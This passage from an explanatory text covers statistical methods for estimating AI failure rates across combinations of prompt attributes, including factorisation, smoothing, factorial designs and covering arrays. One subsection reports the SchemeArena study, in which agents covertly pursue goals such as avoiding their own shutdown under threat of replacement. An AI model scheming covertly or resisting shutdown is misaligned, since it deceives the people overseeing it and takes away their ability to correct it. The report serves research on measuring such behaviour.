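The number of products, *r*, must be at least the rank of the table, so a low-rank table needs only a few. One factor might measure how much a template encourages step-by-step working and how much a question benefits from it. A template that encourages it would then help with arithmetic but not with vocabulary. The evaluator doesn't have to think of this interaction, because the software fits the numbers to the results. Two questions with similar results under every template get similar numbers, even if their wording has nothing in common.

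Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, apply the same idea to a three-way table, or *tensor*, of models, prompts and raters. People are one rater, and the others are automated graders with different instructions or underlying models. The score that rater *k* perceives for model *i* on prompt *j* is

Ψᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ Θᵢᵣ × *A*ⱼᵣ × Γₖᵣ,

where Θ describes the models, *A* the prompts and Γ the raters. The researchers used ten factors. Each rater also has cut-offs that convert the score into the probabilities of the grades on that rater's scale. If a rater compares two models' answers side by side, the probabilities depend on the difference between their scores.

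The method first fits all of these numbers to the automated ratings, which are cheap enough to collect for every prompt. It then holds the numbers for models and prompts fixed and uses the human ratings only to estimate the human row of Γ and the human cut-offs. On BigGen Bench, where people rated answers on a five-point scale, that leaves ten weights and four cut-offs to estimate. Ten per cent of the human ratings there is 278, fewer than one for every two prompts, which is far too few to estimate each prompt separately but reasonable for 14 coefficients.

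With 10% of the human ratings, the method could distinguish some models within narrow categories of prompt. On Gecko, a benchmark for image generators, Imagen and SDXL were about equal on prompts that test compositional language, but Imagen was clearly worse in the "additive" category. On BigGen Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo's largest advantages over LLaMa-2-13b were often on reasoning prompts, while the two were close on many safety prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated a category's score from the single direction that best summarises its prompts' factors. They reported rankings for the categories where one direction summarised the prompts best, so the results are weaker evidence about categories that mix several skills.

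The method also predicted human ratings better than baselines that ignored the automated ratings, and gave good estimates of the average score of a model that people hadn't rated at all. On conversations from LMArena, a site where users compare anonymous models, the researchers estimated that LLaMa-3.3-70b beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 8% of prompts and ties with it on about 24%. They conclude that it could replace Gemini on those 32% with no loss. But they count a tie whenever the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, which may only mean that there are too few data to show which model is better.

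The factorisation assumes that the patterns in human judgements also appear in the automated ratings. Suppose every automated grader accepts unsafe medical advice in Hindi as long as it sounds polite. The ten factors might then not distinguish that advice from good advice, in which case reweighting them couldn't recover the human judgements. The researchers warn about such shared biases. An optional third stage adjusts all the numbers to the human ratings, but it tends to help more with at least a few human ratings per prompt, and the usual confidence intervals no longer apply after it. Even without this stage, the intervals can be too narrow because they treat the numbers from the first stage as exact.

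A table with a single bad cell still fits the low-rank assumption. If the 960-cell table has formats as rows and combinations of the other attributes as columns, one product represents the 1% rate everywhere and a second adds 39 points in the bad cell, so the rank is two. But no other cell shares the second pattern, so the evaluator can learn about it only from answers in that cell, and five may not be enough. Automated graders could help by checking many more answers from the cell, if they can recognise the failure.

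### Averaging over neighbouring prompts

*Kernel smoothing* makes the similarity assumption explicit. To estimate the failure rate for prompts of 50 words, the evaluator averages the results of all prompts, with the most weight on those close to 50 words. If *Z*ᵢ is the length of prompt *i* and *Y*ᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate at length *z* is

Σᵢ *K*((*Z*ᵢ − *z*)/*h*) × *Y*ᵢ / Σᵢ *K*((*Z*ᵢ − *z*)/*h*).

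The *kernel* *K* is a function that is largest at zero and falls off on both sides, often a bell curve. The *bandwidth* *h* sets how quickly it falls off. A wide bandwidth includes more prompts, which reduces the estimate's variance, but some of them may have different failure rates, which adds bias. The method assumes that the rate changes little within a bandwidth, so it blurs any sudden jump. If a model began to fail only when a conversation exceeded the model's memory limit, a wide kernel would make the estimated failure rate rise gradually instead of abruptly.

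Attributes such as language have no natural distance, but an evaluator can count how many attributes differ. Each cell in the 960-cell example has 14 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one attribute. The evaluator could average each cell with its neighbours, giving the cell itself a weight of 1 and each neighbour a smaller or equal weight, which plays the role of the bandwidth:

| Weight on each neighbour | Typical error in an ordinary cell far from the exceptional one | Average estimate for the exceptional cell | Average mean squared error, 960 cells |
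|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 points | 40% | 20.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 points | 17% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.1 points | 3.6% | 2.8 |

With full weight on the neighbours, the average error over the table is seven times smaller than with direct estimates, but the exceptional cell barely stands out. Its 14 neighbours also get an average estimate of 3.6%, so the evaluator can't tell which of the 15 cells is the dangerous one. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif and colleagues use a random forest, which learns from the results which combinations to group together instead of relying on a fixed distance, but it also needs enough failures to learn from.

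Kernel smoothing also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. If prompts are spread evenly, a window that covers a tenth of one attribute's range contains about a tenth of the prompts. With six such attributes, a window that covers a tenth of each range contains about one prompt in a million. An evaluator can widen the window to include more prompts, but then most of them are no longer usefully similar.

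### Using a judge's scores to reduce noise

A wider bandwidth is not the only way to reduce variance. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine kernel smoothing with cheap automated scores in a method called LACE. They want to know a model's accuracy at each value of an attribute such as question length or difficulty. Reliable labels are available for a random sample of the answers, while the automated scores cover all of them. At each value *z*, the estimate is

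*Ȳ*(labelled) − β × (*S̄*(labelled) − *S̄*(all)),

where *Ȳ* is the kernel-weighted average of the labels and *S̄* that of the automated scores.

For example, suppose 6% of the labelled answers near a certain length are failures. A judge model gives these labelled answers an average risk score of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for all answers near that length, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly more failures than usual. If β is 0.5, LACE lowers the estimate by 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.08) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to 5%. As in prediction-powered inference, a consistent error in the judge's scores cancels out in the subtraction.

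Ordinary prediction-powered inference applies the same correction with a single score and a β of 1. This can increase the noise because, by the paper's variance formula, a β of 1 helps only if a rise of 0.1 in the judge's score goes with a rise of more than 0.05 in the actual rate. LACE estimates β from the labelled answers near *z*, with a ridge penalty, so a score that is informative about hard questions but not easy ones can get a different β for each. It also uses several scores, each with its own coefficient.

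Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on eight benchmarks with 500 questions each and three models. They used six automated scores, including a judge's ratings, comparisons with the answers of other models, and the tested model's own confidence. For each benchmark and model, they drew 50, 100 or 200 labelled answers at random, and repeated this 100 times. The *relative efficiency* of a method is the mean squared error of kernel smoothing with the labels alone, divided by the method's own:

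| Method | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.00 |
| Local prediction-powered inference | 0.62 |
| Stratified prediction-powered inference | 0.79 |
| Prediction-powered conditional inference | 1.26 |
| Predictions from a regression on all six scores | 2.65 |
| LACE | 5.53 |

LACE was the best method in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of labels. Comparisons with the answers of other models contributed most. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, which cost about 3% as much as Claude Opus 4.6, the median efficiency was still around 4. The comparison with the prediction-powered methods is less decisive than it looks in the table, because some of those methods had to be adapted. For example, the stratified method was designed to estimate an overall average, not a curve.

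The figure of 5.53 also depends on which curve is treated as correct. The researchers compared every estimate with the curve that kernel smoothing would give, at the same bandwidth, if all 500 answers had labels. The comparison therefore leaves out the error from smoothing and the error from having only 500 questions. When 200 of the 500 answers have labels, the paper's formula for estimating true accuracy in the wider population of questions limits the gain to 500/200 = 2.5, but the measured efficiency was 5.43. In a simulation with a known true curve and new questions each time, LACE still had the best result, with an efficiency of 2.13. That figure is a better guide to how much an evaluator would gain in practice.

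An accurate estimate of the smoothed curve can also be inaccurate for individual prompts. The bandwidth was about 0.46 standard deviations of the attribute, so if question lengths had a standard deviation of 20 words, prompts 9 words longer or shorter would still get 61% of the full weight. If a model failed on every question of exactly 50 words, the curve would average these failures with many successes at nearby lengths, and a method could match the curve perfectly without revealing the problem.

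The most relevant results for a table of separate cells come from a smaller test without smoothing between levels. ScienceQA has questions for 11 school grades, so 50 labels provide fewer than five per grade, about the same as in the 960-cell example. With 50 labels, LACE's mean squared error was 1.5 to 3 times that of the labels alone, depending on the model. Five labels are too few to estimate six coefficients, even with a penalty. With 200 labels, LACE was again better than the labels alone, with efficiencies from 1.45 to 1.72.

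LACE can also miss rare failures. It estimates β from how the labels vary with the automated scores. If no labelled answer in a cell is a failure, the labels don't vary and the estimated β is zero. LACE then returns the direct estimate of 0%, even if the judge flags dozens of unlabelled answers in that cell. With five labels per cell, this would happen in most cells of the 960-cell example, and occasionally in the exceptional cell. An evaluator should therefore look at the judge's flags and label some of the flagged answers before relying on the estimate.

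## Choosing which combinations to test

The estimation methods so far work with whatever answers the evaluator has collected, but the evaluator can also choose which cells to test. In the 960-cell example, the evaluator doesn't have to spread the 4,800 answers over every cell. Collecting 60 answers in each of 80 cells would take the same number of answers and give a much better estimate of the rates in those cells, but the evaluator would have to infer the other 880 rates.

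The simplest choice is to draw cells at random. A *fractional factorial design* is a balanced selection of cells that lets the evaluator separate the effects of different attributes. In the simplest kind, each level of one attribute appears equally often with each level of every other attribute. A *covering array* requires only that every combination of levels of any *t* attributes appear at least once. The evaluator can also start from a plain baseline prompt and test changes to one attribute, then to two.

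| Choice of cells | Cells tested | Answers per cell | Chance of testing the exceptional cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 960 | 5 | 100% |
| Random cells | 80 | 60 | 8.3% |
| Fractional factorial design | 240 | 20 | 25% |
| Covering array for all triples | 80 | 60 | 8.3% |
| Baseline, single changes and pairs | 93 | about 52 | 0% |

The last row assumes a baseline of a neutral English question about schoolwork, with no list, role or document. The exceptional cell differs from this baseline in all six attributes. The chances for the design and the array assume that the evaluator randomly assigns levels to positions in the plan.

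None of these selections is a good way to find the exceptional cell. Collecting five answers in every cell produces two or more failures in the exceptional one 66% of the time, while the best selection leaves it untested 75% of the time. Selecting cells makes more sense when the table is too large to test in full, or when the evaluator has a different goal. Random cells, for instance, give an unbiased estimate of the average rate without any assumption about interactions. All of these plans are fixed in advance, unlike adaptive search, which uses early results to choose later tests.

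### A complete two-by-two design

A *complete factorial design* tests every combination of levels. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used one in *SchemeArena* to study scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with its task. They placed five models in 400 invented workplace scenarios, each with files, software tools and a harmless task. The two attributes were whether the instructions gave the agent a long-term goal, such as avoiding its own shutdown, and whether they applied pressure by warning that failure would lead to replacement by another model.

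| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No long-term goal | 21.7% to 31.9% schemed | 2.0 to 8.5 points more |
| Long-term goal | 74.4% to 81.2% schemed (four models) | little further increase |

The goal has a far larger effect than the pressure, which adds at most a few points with or without a goal. Any interaction between the two is therefore also small by comparison.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it when the instructions included a long-term goal. This filter favours scenarios in which a goal leads to scheming, so it may exaggerate both the rates and the effect of the goal.

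The automated grader is another reason for caution, especially about the lower rates. Compared with human labels, its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged cases that people also labelled as scheming) were both 83.03%, and it missed no case of scheming. These figures can all be true only if the grader flagged every case in the comparison, so the comparison does not measure how well it recognises innocent behaviour.

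If the researchers had tested only two settings, one with neither feature and one with both, they would have seen a steep rise without knowing which feature caused it. Two effects are *confounded* when a set of tests can't separate them.

### Confounding in four tests

Three yes-or-no attributes have eight combinations, and an evaluator might want to test only four. Take the invented failure rates from the earlier table of documents and lists, and suppose that urgency makes no difference at all:

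| Document attached | List requested | Urgent | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 4% |
| yes | no | no | 8% |
| no | yes | no | 6% |
| yes | yes | yes | 18% |

This selection includes each level twice and each pair of levels once, but it makes an interaction between documents and lists look like an effect of urgency. The urgent prompts are exactly those with both a document and a list, or neither. Those prompts fail 2 points more often than the separate effects predict, and prompts with just one of the two features fail 2 points less often. This accounts for the whole 4-point difference between the average failure rates of the urgent prompts (11%) and the others (7%).

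With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the rule behind the table is

urgent = document × list.

The column for urgency is identical to the column for the interaction between "document" and "list", so no calculation can separate the two effects. Collecting more answers per test would make the estimate of 4 points more precise, but it would still be wrong. The other two attributes have the same problem. Since a column multiplied by itself is always +1, multiplying both sides of urgent = document × list by "list" gives document = list × urgent, and multiplying by "document" gives list = document × urgent. Every main effect in this design is therefore confounded with the interaction of the other two attributes.

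*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of an engineering handbook from NIST, the American standards agency, works through the same design. The estimate is useful if the interaction is small compared with the main effect, an assumption the handbook calls *sparsity of effects*. An evaluator who doubts this assumption can test the other half of the combinations, as NIST suggests for a larger design. In the example, urgency appears to reduce the failure rate by 4 points in the other half, and averaging the two estimates gives the correct effect, zero.

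Evaluators accept some confounding because fractional designs use the data efficiently. With 1,200 answers per test, each main effect in the example compares 2,400 answers with another 2,400. If the evaluator instead used the four tests for a baseline and three single changes, each comparison would have 1,200 answers on each side, and the estimated effect would have twice the variance.

### Larger fractions

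With more attributes, testing a fraction of the combinations can leave the main effects confounded only with interactions among several attributes, which are often small. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, applied this to the training of small language models instead of prompts. Five possible changes to the training recipe gave 32 combinations, and Sengupta tested the 16 that included an odd number of changes. This design confounds each main effect only with the interaction of the other four changes, and each two-way interaction only with the interaction of the other three.

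The three largest main effects reduced the model's prediction error by 0.098, 0.051 and 0.037. The largest two-way interaction was 0.012, so the effects were mostly additive. One change, a type of gate, reduced the error by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline but had almost no effect on average across the tested combinations, so testing one change at a time would have overestimated its benefit.

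Sengupta also ran every combination a second time with a different random seed. The first 16 results were all needed to determine 16 coefficients, so they could not also be used to measure chance variation. A standard workaround, which estimates the noise from the spread of the effects, gave an estimate about six times too high and hid a real gain from one of the changes. The repeats corrected the noise estimate but could not remove the confounding, because they used the same combinations. A measured effect close to zero could still be the sum of two large effects with opposite signs.

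Researchers have begun to use such designs for prompts. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) varied four features of prompts for a DeepSeek model, including prompt length and whether an assigned role came before or after the problem, and compared designs that used the same number of responses. *TCARD* (2026) had 15 optional prompt components, such as a role or an instruction to check the answer. Each prompt had to contain exactly three, which allows 455 combinations. The paper used a design to choose 21 of these and tested each on 200 maths problems. Twenty-one results are enough to estimate the separate effects of the 15 components, but too few to also estimate the 105 interactions between pairs.

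Balance is harder to achieve when attributes have different numbers of levels. In the 960-cell example, language and topic have 20 pairs of levels, language and role have 16, and topic and tone have 15. The number of tests must be divisible by all three, so the smallest balanced selection has 240 cells. One such selection includes every combination of language, topic, tone and role, with the language and role determining whether the prompt has a list and whether it has a document. If the model did badly on certain combinations of language and role, part of that weakness could be mistaken for an effect of lists.

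### Covering arrays

A covering array gives up this balance, so it can be much smaller. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four software settings: operating system, browser, network and database. These settings have 34 valid combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every valid pair of values.

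A few tests can cover many pairs because each test contains several. The six attributes in the 960-cell example form 15 pairs, so one test covers 15 of the 163 pairs of levels. The array needs at least 20 tests, because language and topic alone have 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of levels and each test can include only one of them. In general, covering every combination of levels for any *t* attributes takes at least as many tests as the product of the *t* largest numbers of levels, which is 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 for triples. In this table, 20 tests are enough to cover all pairs and 80 are enough to cover all triples.

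| Combinations covered | Minimum number of tests | Chance of including a given cell |
|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 20 | 2.1% |
| all triples | 80 | 8.3% |
| all sets of four levels | 240 | 25% |
| all sets of five levels | 480 | 50% |
| all full combinations | 960 | 100% |

The minimum number of tests hardly grows when the evaluator adds attributes. For the larger table with 24,000 cells, the minimum is 25 tests to cover all pairs and 125 to cover all triples, although the number actually needed may be somewhat higher.

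If a failure depends on just two levels, the array is certain to include that pair. Suppose the model gave bad answers to all health questions in French. Twenty random cells would miss that pair about 35% of the time, and on average they would miss about a fifth of all 163 pairs. But the exceptional cell depends on all six levels, and 20 tests include any given full combination only about 2% of the time. The array covers all 15 pairs of levels from the exceptional cell, but probably in other cells, where the model fails 1% of the time. The guarantee also depends on how the evaluator divides prompts into attributes, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out.

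A test can include a combination that causes failures without revealing one. A conventional program usually fails every time the conditions for a fault are present, so one test is enough. If a language model fails 10% of the time under those conditions, the evaluator needs 29 answers per test for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 580 answers for an array of 20 tests. About five of the 20 tests would also give a false alarm, since an ordinary cell has a 25% chance of a failure in 29 answers. If one test clearly stands out, the evaluator still has to work out which of its 15 pairs of levels is responsible, or whether the problem needs more than two levels.

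### How many attributes does a failure involve?

The case for covering arrays assumes that most failures depend on only a few conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, gathered evidence for this from several kinds of software. In 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States, 109 reports gave enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected all but three of these faults (97%), and none needed more than four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

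If no failure needs more than *n* conditions, testing all combinations of *n* values is as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues consider a device with 20 inputs that each take ten values. Testing everything would take 10²⁰ tests, but about 20,000 could cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

Testing pairs alone is less reliable than the medical devices suggest. Pairwise tests of a NASA spacecraft's planning software detected over 80% of some types of fault but only about half of the engine and interface faults. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) put the detection rate across studies at 50% to 97%. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six values, though even this isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

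These studies may also underestimate how many conditions a failure can need. The medical data leave out 233 of 342 recalls because the reports were too vague, and a failure that needs eight conditions would rarely occur, so users would rarely report it. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the evidence from six such studies "certainly not conclusive".

The rule may not carry over to language models. A typical software fault sits in a particular piece of code, which runs only when a few conditions are met. Most of a language model's behaviour has no such explicit conditions, and many attributes can each make a failure slightly more likely. Suppose a plain prompt fails 0.1% of the time and each of six attributes triples the odds. With two attributes the failure rate is only 0.9%, but with all six it is 42%. The attributes don't interact on the log-odds scale,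 yet an evaluator who tested only pairs of them would see almost no failures. A regression could predict the 42% if the evaluator had enough answers to measure how much each attribute raises the odds.

The prompt experiment by Jadhav and colleagues shows how much a third attribute can matter. When GPT-4o had to answer in JSON as a generic developer, it solved 75.0% of the programming problems with no urgency, 84.8% with moderate urgency and 79.3% with extreme urgency. Nine tests could cover every pair of attribute values in their 27 combinations, but only one of the nine would combine JSON with the generic developer, so the tests would measure just one of these three scores. The gaps between the experiment's predicted and actual scores could come from interactions between pairs of attributes, among triples or both, so they don't show whether testing pairs is enough.

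In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) found some evidence that pairs matter for learned systems. They trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four attributes, such as the digit and the density of the ink. At a rotation of 30 degrees, accuracy was 76% on images whose pairs of levels had all occurred in training and 51% on images with at least one new pair. But the result depended on the choice of attributes, since coverage was unrelated to accuracy without the attribute that captured the image's general appearance. Cody and colleagues also warn that testing a combination once may not be enough, because the faults of learned systems don't always recur.

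For language models, then, the rule is a hypothesis that an evaluator should check, for example by testing some complicated combinations and comparing the results with predictions made from simpler ones.

### Predicting complicated combinations from simple ones

TestifAI, a method by Arif and colleagues, uses testing mainly to make such predictions. It runs every test with one or two changes to the input and predicts the results for three or four changes. The changes are distortions such as blur, each with five levels of severity and a zero level that leaves the input unchanged. Each result is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly.

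With three distortions there are 216 combinations: one without any distortion, 15 with a single distortion, 75 with two and 125 with three. If the distortions acted independently, the 15 single tests would be enough. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time with one distortion, 80% with another and 70% with a third, the predicted accuracy with all three is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504.

Arif and colleagues suggest checking this assumption by comparing the 75 tests of pairs with the products of single results. The calculation needs a correction when the model makes mistakes on undistorted inputs, because it counts those mistakes once for each distortion. For example, if a classifier's normal accuracy on undistorted inputs is 91.2%, its predicted accuracy under three harmless distortions would be 0.912³, or 76%. Dividing each single result by the normal accuracy, then multiplying the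 product by that accuracy once, avoids the problem.

TestifAI measures accuracy on the 91 combinations with up to two distortions, then predicts it for the remaining 125 without assuming that the distortions act independently. To do this, it trains a random forest of 100 decision trees on the individual outcomes, which the trees sort by the severity of each distortion. The trees can learn, for instance, that blur does more damage when the contrast is also high.

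The researchers tried this on five tasks and ran all the combinations to check the predictions. Four tasks used images: handwritten digits, small photographs, objects in driving scenes and traffic signs. The fifth was a language task, in which a RoBERTa classifier, not a chat model, judged whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. The distortions in that task were synonyms, typos, contractions and punctuation changes.

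Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7%, but the error is larger in some parts of the table. In the most severe region, where all three distortions are at level 3 or higher and none of the combinations were used to train the forest, the largest error on any task was 10.9 percentage points. These are errors in regional averages, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. For single combinations, more than 90% of the errors were within 10 points, but this includes the 91 combinations used for training. If all the larger errors were among the other 125, up to one in six of those predictions could be off by more than 10 points.

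A random forest may also overestimate accuracy on severe combinations. Its predictions are averages of outcomes in its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the worst of them, even if a third distortion lowers accuracy much further. The researchers also chose the forest's settings by checking its errors on some real tests with three distortions. An evaluator who had run only the simpler tests couldn't do this.

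They then compared choosing the training tests from simplest to hardest with choosing them at random from the whole table. For the same number of tests, starting with the simplest gave a lower mean squared error, with both three and four distortions. On most tasks it reached good accuracy after testing 20% to 30% of the table, while random selection improved more slowly and varied more between attempts. Each method was scored on the combinations it had left untested, so the two were scored on different sets. Even so, the simple tests clearly helped predict the results of the harder ones. Leaving out the combinations of three distortions saved 58% of the model runs, and stopping each test once its estimate had settled raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the image tasks.

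Prompt attributes are harder to work with than image corruptions. More blur usually makes an image harder to recognise, so results at low severity give some information about results at high severity. Languages have no order of severity and no zero level, so the evaluator has to choose a baseline, and that choice affects which combinations count as simple. Each test in the experiment also used between 1,000 and about 12,600 inputs, enough for the forest to learn from small differences in accuracy. With only five answers per test, it would be learning mostly from noise.

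Arif and colleagues warn that the predictions may be wrong when three or more distortions interact in a way that can't be seen in tests of pairs. If an evaluator suspects this, they recommend adding a modest number of tests with three distortions, which improved their own predictions for combinations of four. In the 960-cell example, the predictions would have to cover cells much further from those tested. The 93 simplest cells differ from the baseline in at most two attributes, while 647 cells, two thirds of the table, differ from it in four or more. A forest trained on the simplest cells would predict a failure rate of about 1% for the exceptional cell, and adding all 220 cells with three changes would not change that prediction.

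## How smoothing hides rare failures

Most of the methods applied to the 960-cell example put the exceptional cell's failure rate at a few per cent, although the true rate is 40%. This can happen when the evaluator averages the cell with harmless ones, leaves the relevant interaction out of a regression, pools the cell strongly because it has few answers, or never records an attribute that the failure depends on.

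| Cause | Case in the 960-cell example | Average estimate where the true rate is 40% | Effect of more answers per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over cells | Tone, list and role ignored | 2.6% | none |
| Omitted interactions | Additive regression | 1.6% | none |
| Strong pooling | Five answers per cell, pooled towards the overall average | 3.9% | estimate approaches 40% |
| Unrecorded attribute | No test prompt has a document | 1% | none |

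Collecting more answers per cell corrects only the pooled estimate. In the other three cases, it makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centered on the same wrong value.

Averaging is the easiest kind of smoothing to undo, because the separate results are still in the data. Often the evaluator averages only when writing up the results. Even if the evaluator knew all 960 cell rates exactly, a summary by language would show 1.16% for French and 1.00% for each of the other languages. Few readers would suspect that the difference comes from one cell with a rate of 40%.

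### One bad cell in an additive regression

An omitted interaction is harder to notice because the regression still gives a separate estimate for every cell. Suppose the evaluator fits the additive model by least squares, with the same number of answers in each cell. The fitted rate for a cell is then the overall average plus one adjustment for each attribute. For example, the adjustment for French is the average rate of the French cells minus the overall average.

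The exceptional cell is 39 points above the others. It raises the overall average by 39/960 points and the average of the 240 French cells by 39/240 points, so on average the adjustment for French is

39/240 − 39/960 = 39 × 3/960.

The 3 is the number of coefficients for language, which has four levels. Every attribute works the same way, so the fitted excess in the exceptional cell is

39 × (1 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 1)/960 = 39 × 15/960 = 0.61 points.

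The additive model therefore puts the cell at 1.6%. Interactions add their own coefficients to the sum, which gives a general rule for this table:

fitted rate = 1% + 39 points × (number of coefficients / number of cells).

| Interactions included | Coefficients | Fitted rate in the exceptional cell |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 1.6% |
| up to pairs | 93 | 4.8% |
| up to triples | 313 | 13.7% |
| up to four attributes | 642 | 27.1% |
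| up to five attributes | 888 | 37.1% |
| all | 960 | 40% |

The rule doesn't depend on the number of answers, so an evaluator who collected a million answers per cell would still get 1.6% from the additive model, with a very narrow confidence interval. An additive logistic model uses a different formula, but its estimate for the cell is also below 2%.

Smoothing shifts the missing percentage points to other cells. A cell that differs from the exceptional one only in not requesting a list gets a fitted rate of 1.5%, and a cell that shares none of the exceptional cell's levels gets 0.8%, though both have a true rate of 1%. The exceptional cell still has the highest fitted rate on average, but it is only 0.08 points higher than the rate for the cell without a list. With five answers per cell, that difference varies by about 0.3 points by chance, so the ranking is unreliable too.

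Pooling behaves differently because each cell's estimate gives some weight to that cell's own answers. Si shows that, in survey estimates, the pull towards the shared prediction disappears as a cell's sample grows. When the prior has the weight of 50 answers, the average estimate for the exceptional cell rises from 4.5% with five answers to 39.6% with 5,000. The pull also fades when the shared prediction comes from an additive regression, as long as the model has a separate term for each cell.

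### Attributes that nobody recorded

Suppose the evaluator never records whether a prompt includes a document. Urgent health questions from French-speaking parents who want a list then form a single cell, and its measured failure rate depends on how many of the test prompts include a document. The rate is 20.5% if half of them do, 2.95% if one in twenty does, and 1% if none does. The evaluator can't correct the rate by splitting the cell, because the data don't show which prompts include a document.

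With only one answer per prompt, an evaluator can't tell whether a cell's failures are concentrated in a few prompts. A cell in which one prompt in twenty always fails produces the same mix of results as a cell in which every prompt fails one time in twenty. Collecting several answers to each prompt adds little to the estimate of a cell's rate, but it can distinguish these two cases, because in the first cell the failures all come from a few prompts. If the failures cluster, the evaluator can read those prompts and look for something they have in common.

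### Too few extremes among pooled estimates

Pooling can misrepresent a table even when the statistical model is correct and no attribute is missing. Thomas Louis proved in 1984, for normally distributed data, that pooled estimates vary less than the true values they estimate. Malay Ghosh extended the result to other distributions in 1992. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) explains that the two spreads match only if the data leave no uncertainty about how the true values differ.

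The size of the effect depends on the weight *w* given to each cell's own data. If the true rates have variance *A*, the pooled estimates have variance *w* × *A*. In the 960-cell example, the standard deviation is 1.3 points for the true rates, 4.7 for the direct estimates and 0.3 for the pooled estimates.

The consequences are easier to see in a table with less extreme rates. Take another 960 cells whose true rates are normally distributed around 6% with a standard deviation of 2 points. With about 140 answers per cell, the sampling error is also about 2 points, so *w* is one half. The expected number of cells above a limit of 10% is then:

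| | Cells above 10% |
|---|---|
| True rates | 22 |
| Direct estimates | 75 |
| Pooled estimates | 2 |

Each pooled estimate is still the best single guess for its cell, but the true rate may be higher. A cell with an estimate of 9%, for example, has a 24% chance of a true rate above the 10% limit. About 24 of a hundred such cells exceed the limit, but all of them have estimates below it because nobody knows which ones do. To estimate how many cells exceed the limit, an evaluator should add up these probabilities over the whole table instead of counting the estimates above 10%. The expected total is then 22, which is the correct number.

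*The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) therefore separates three tasks in education trials with many sites: estimating each site's effect, ranking the sites, and estimating how the effects are distributed. One method it describes, *constrained Bayes*, stretches the pooled estimates away from their average until they have the right spread. In the table above, this would put about 22 estimates over the limit, but the mean squared error would be 17% higher than with ordinary pooling.

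Stretching works badly in the 960-cell example because it restores the spread of the distribution but not its shape. It improves the estimate after two failures in five, raising it from 3.9% to 11.5%, but it also raises the estimate after one failure to about 6%, so about 47 ordinary cells would exceed a limit of 5%. Nearly all of the true variance comes from a single cell, and stretching spreads it over every cell that happened to have a failure.

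### Cells with unequal amounts of data

Pooling preserves the ranking of cells by failure rate in the 960-cell example, but it can reverse the ranking when some cells have much more data than others. With a prior worth 50 answers, a cell with 50 failures in 500 answers gets an estimate of 9.2%, while a cell with two failures in five gets 4.5%. If the second cell's true failure rate is near 40%, an evaluator who works down the ranking will start with a cell that fails about a quarter as often.

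Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, measured this effect by simulating kidney cancer deaths in American counties, using true rates unrelated to a county's population or location. They mapped the top 10% of counties by raw rate and then by pooled estimate. The average county had 80,000 people. Counties with the highest raw rates averaged 16,000, because a few chance deaths make a large difference in a small population. Those with the highest pooled estimates averaged 190,000, because pooling had moved the small counties close to the national average. The raw map wrongly highlighted the sparsely populated Plains states, and the pooled map left almost all of them out.

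Places with little data also look more uniform than they are. Gelman and Price give the example of radon, a radioactive gas, in homes in the mid-Atlantic states. Much of West Virginia had few measurements, so pooled estimates there would be nearly equal even if the true levels varied widely. The same can happen in a table of prompts from real traffic. If few Korean users attach documents, the estimates in the cells for Korean prompts with documents will all be close to the shared prediction, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model handles them all equally well.

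Highlighting only statistically significant cells doesn't solve the problem, since even a small difference is significant in a cell with enough data. Gelman and Price suggest drawing several complete maps, each showing a set of county rates chosen at random from the distribution of rates that fit the data. A county without data is among the top 10% on about a tenth of the maps, while a well-measured county with a very high rate is among them on nearly every map. If the statistical model is correct, a county's sample size doesn't affect its overall chance of being highlighted. But Gelman and Price expect most audiences to find several maps confusing, and they know of no satisfactory single map.

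### How often smoothing misses a raised risk

Epidemiologists have studied these errors in simulations where they know the true risks. Richardson, Thomson and colleagues used the 532 wards of Yorkshire in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies* (2004), with expected case numbers based on prostate cancer. They raised the risk in a few isolated wards, in one group of four neighbouring wards, or in 20 groups of neighbouring wards, with group sizes varying. They also varied the size of the increase and the number of expected cases, and simulated each of the 36 scenarios 100 times. Their main model pulls each ward's estimate towards the averages for its neighbours and for the region.

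The results for one of the isolated wards show how much the estimates shrink. A risk of 1 is normal. A ward counts as detected if the model gives at least an 80% probability that its risk is above 1:

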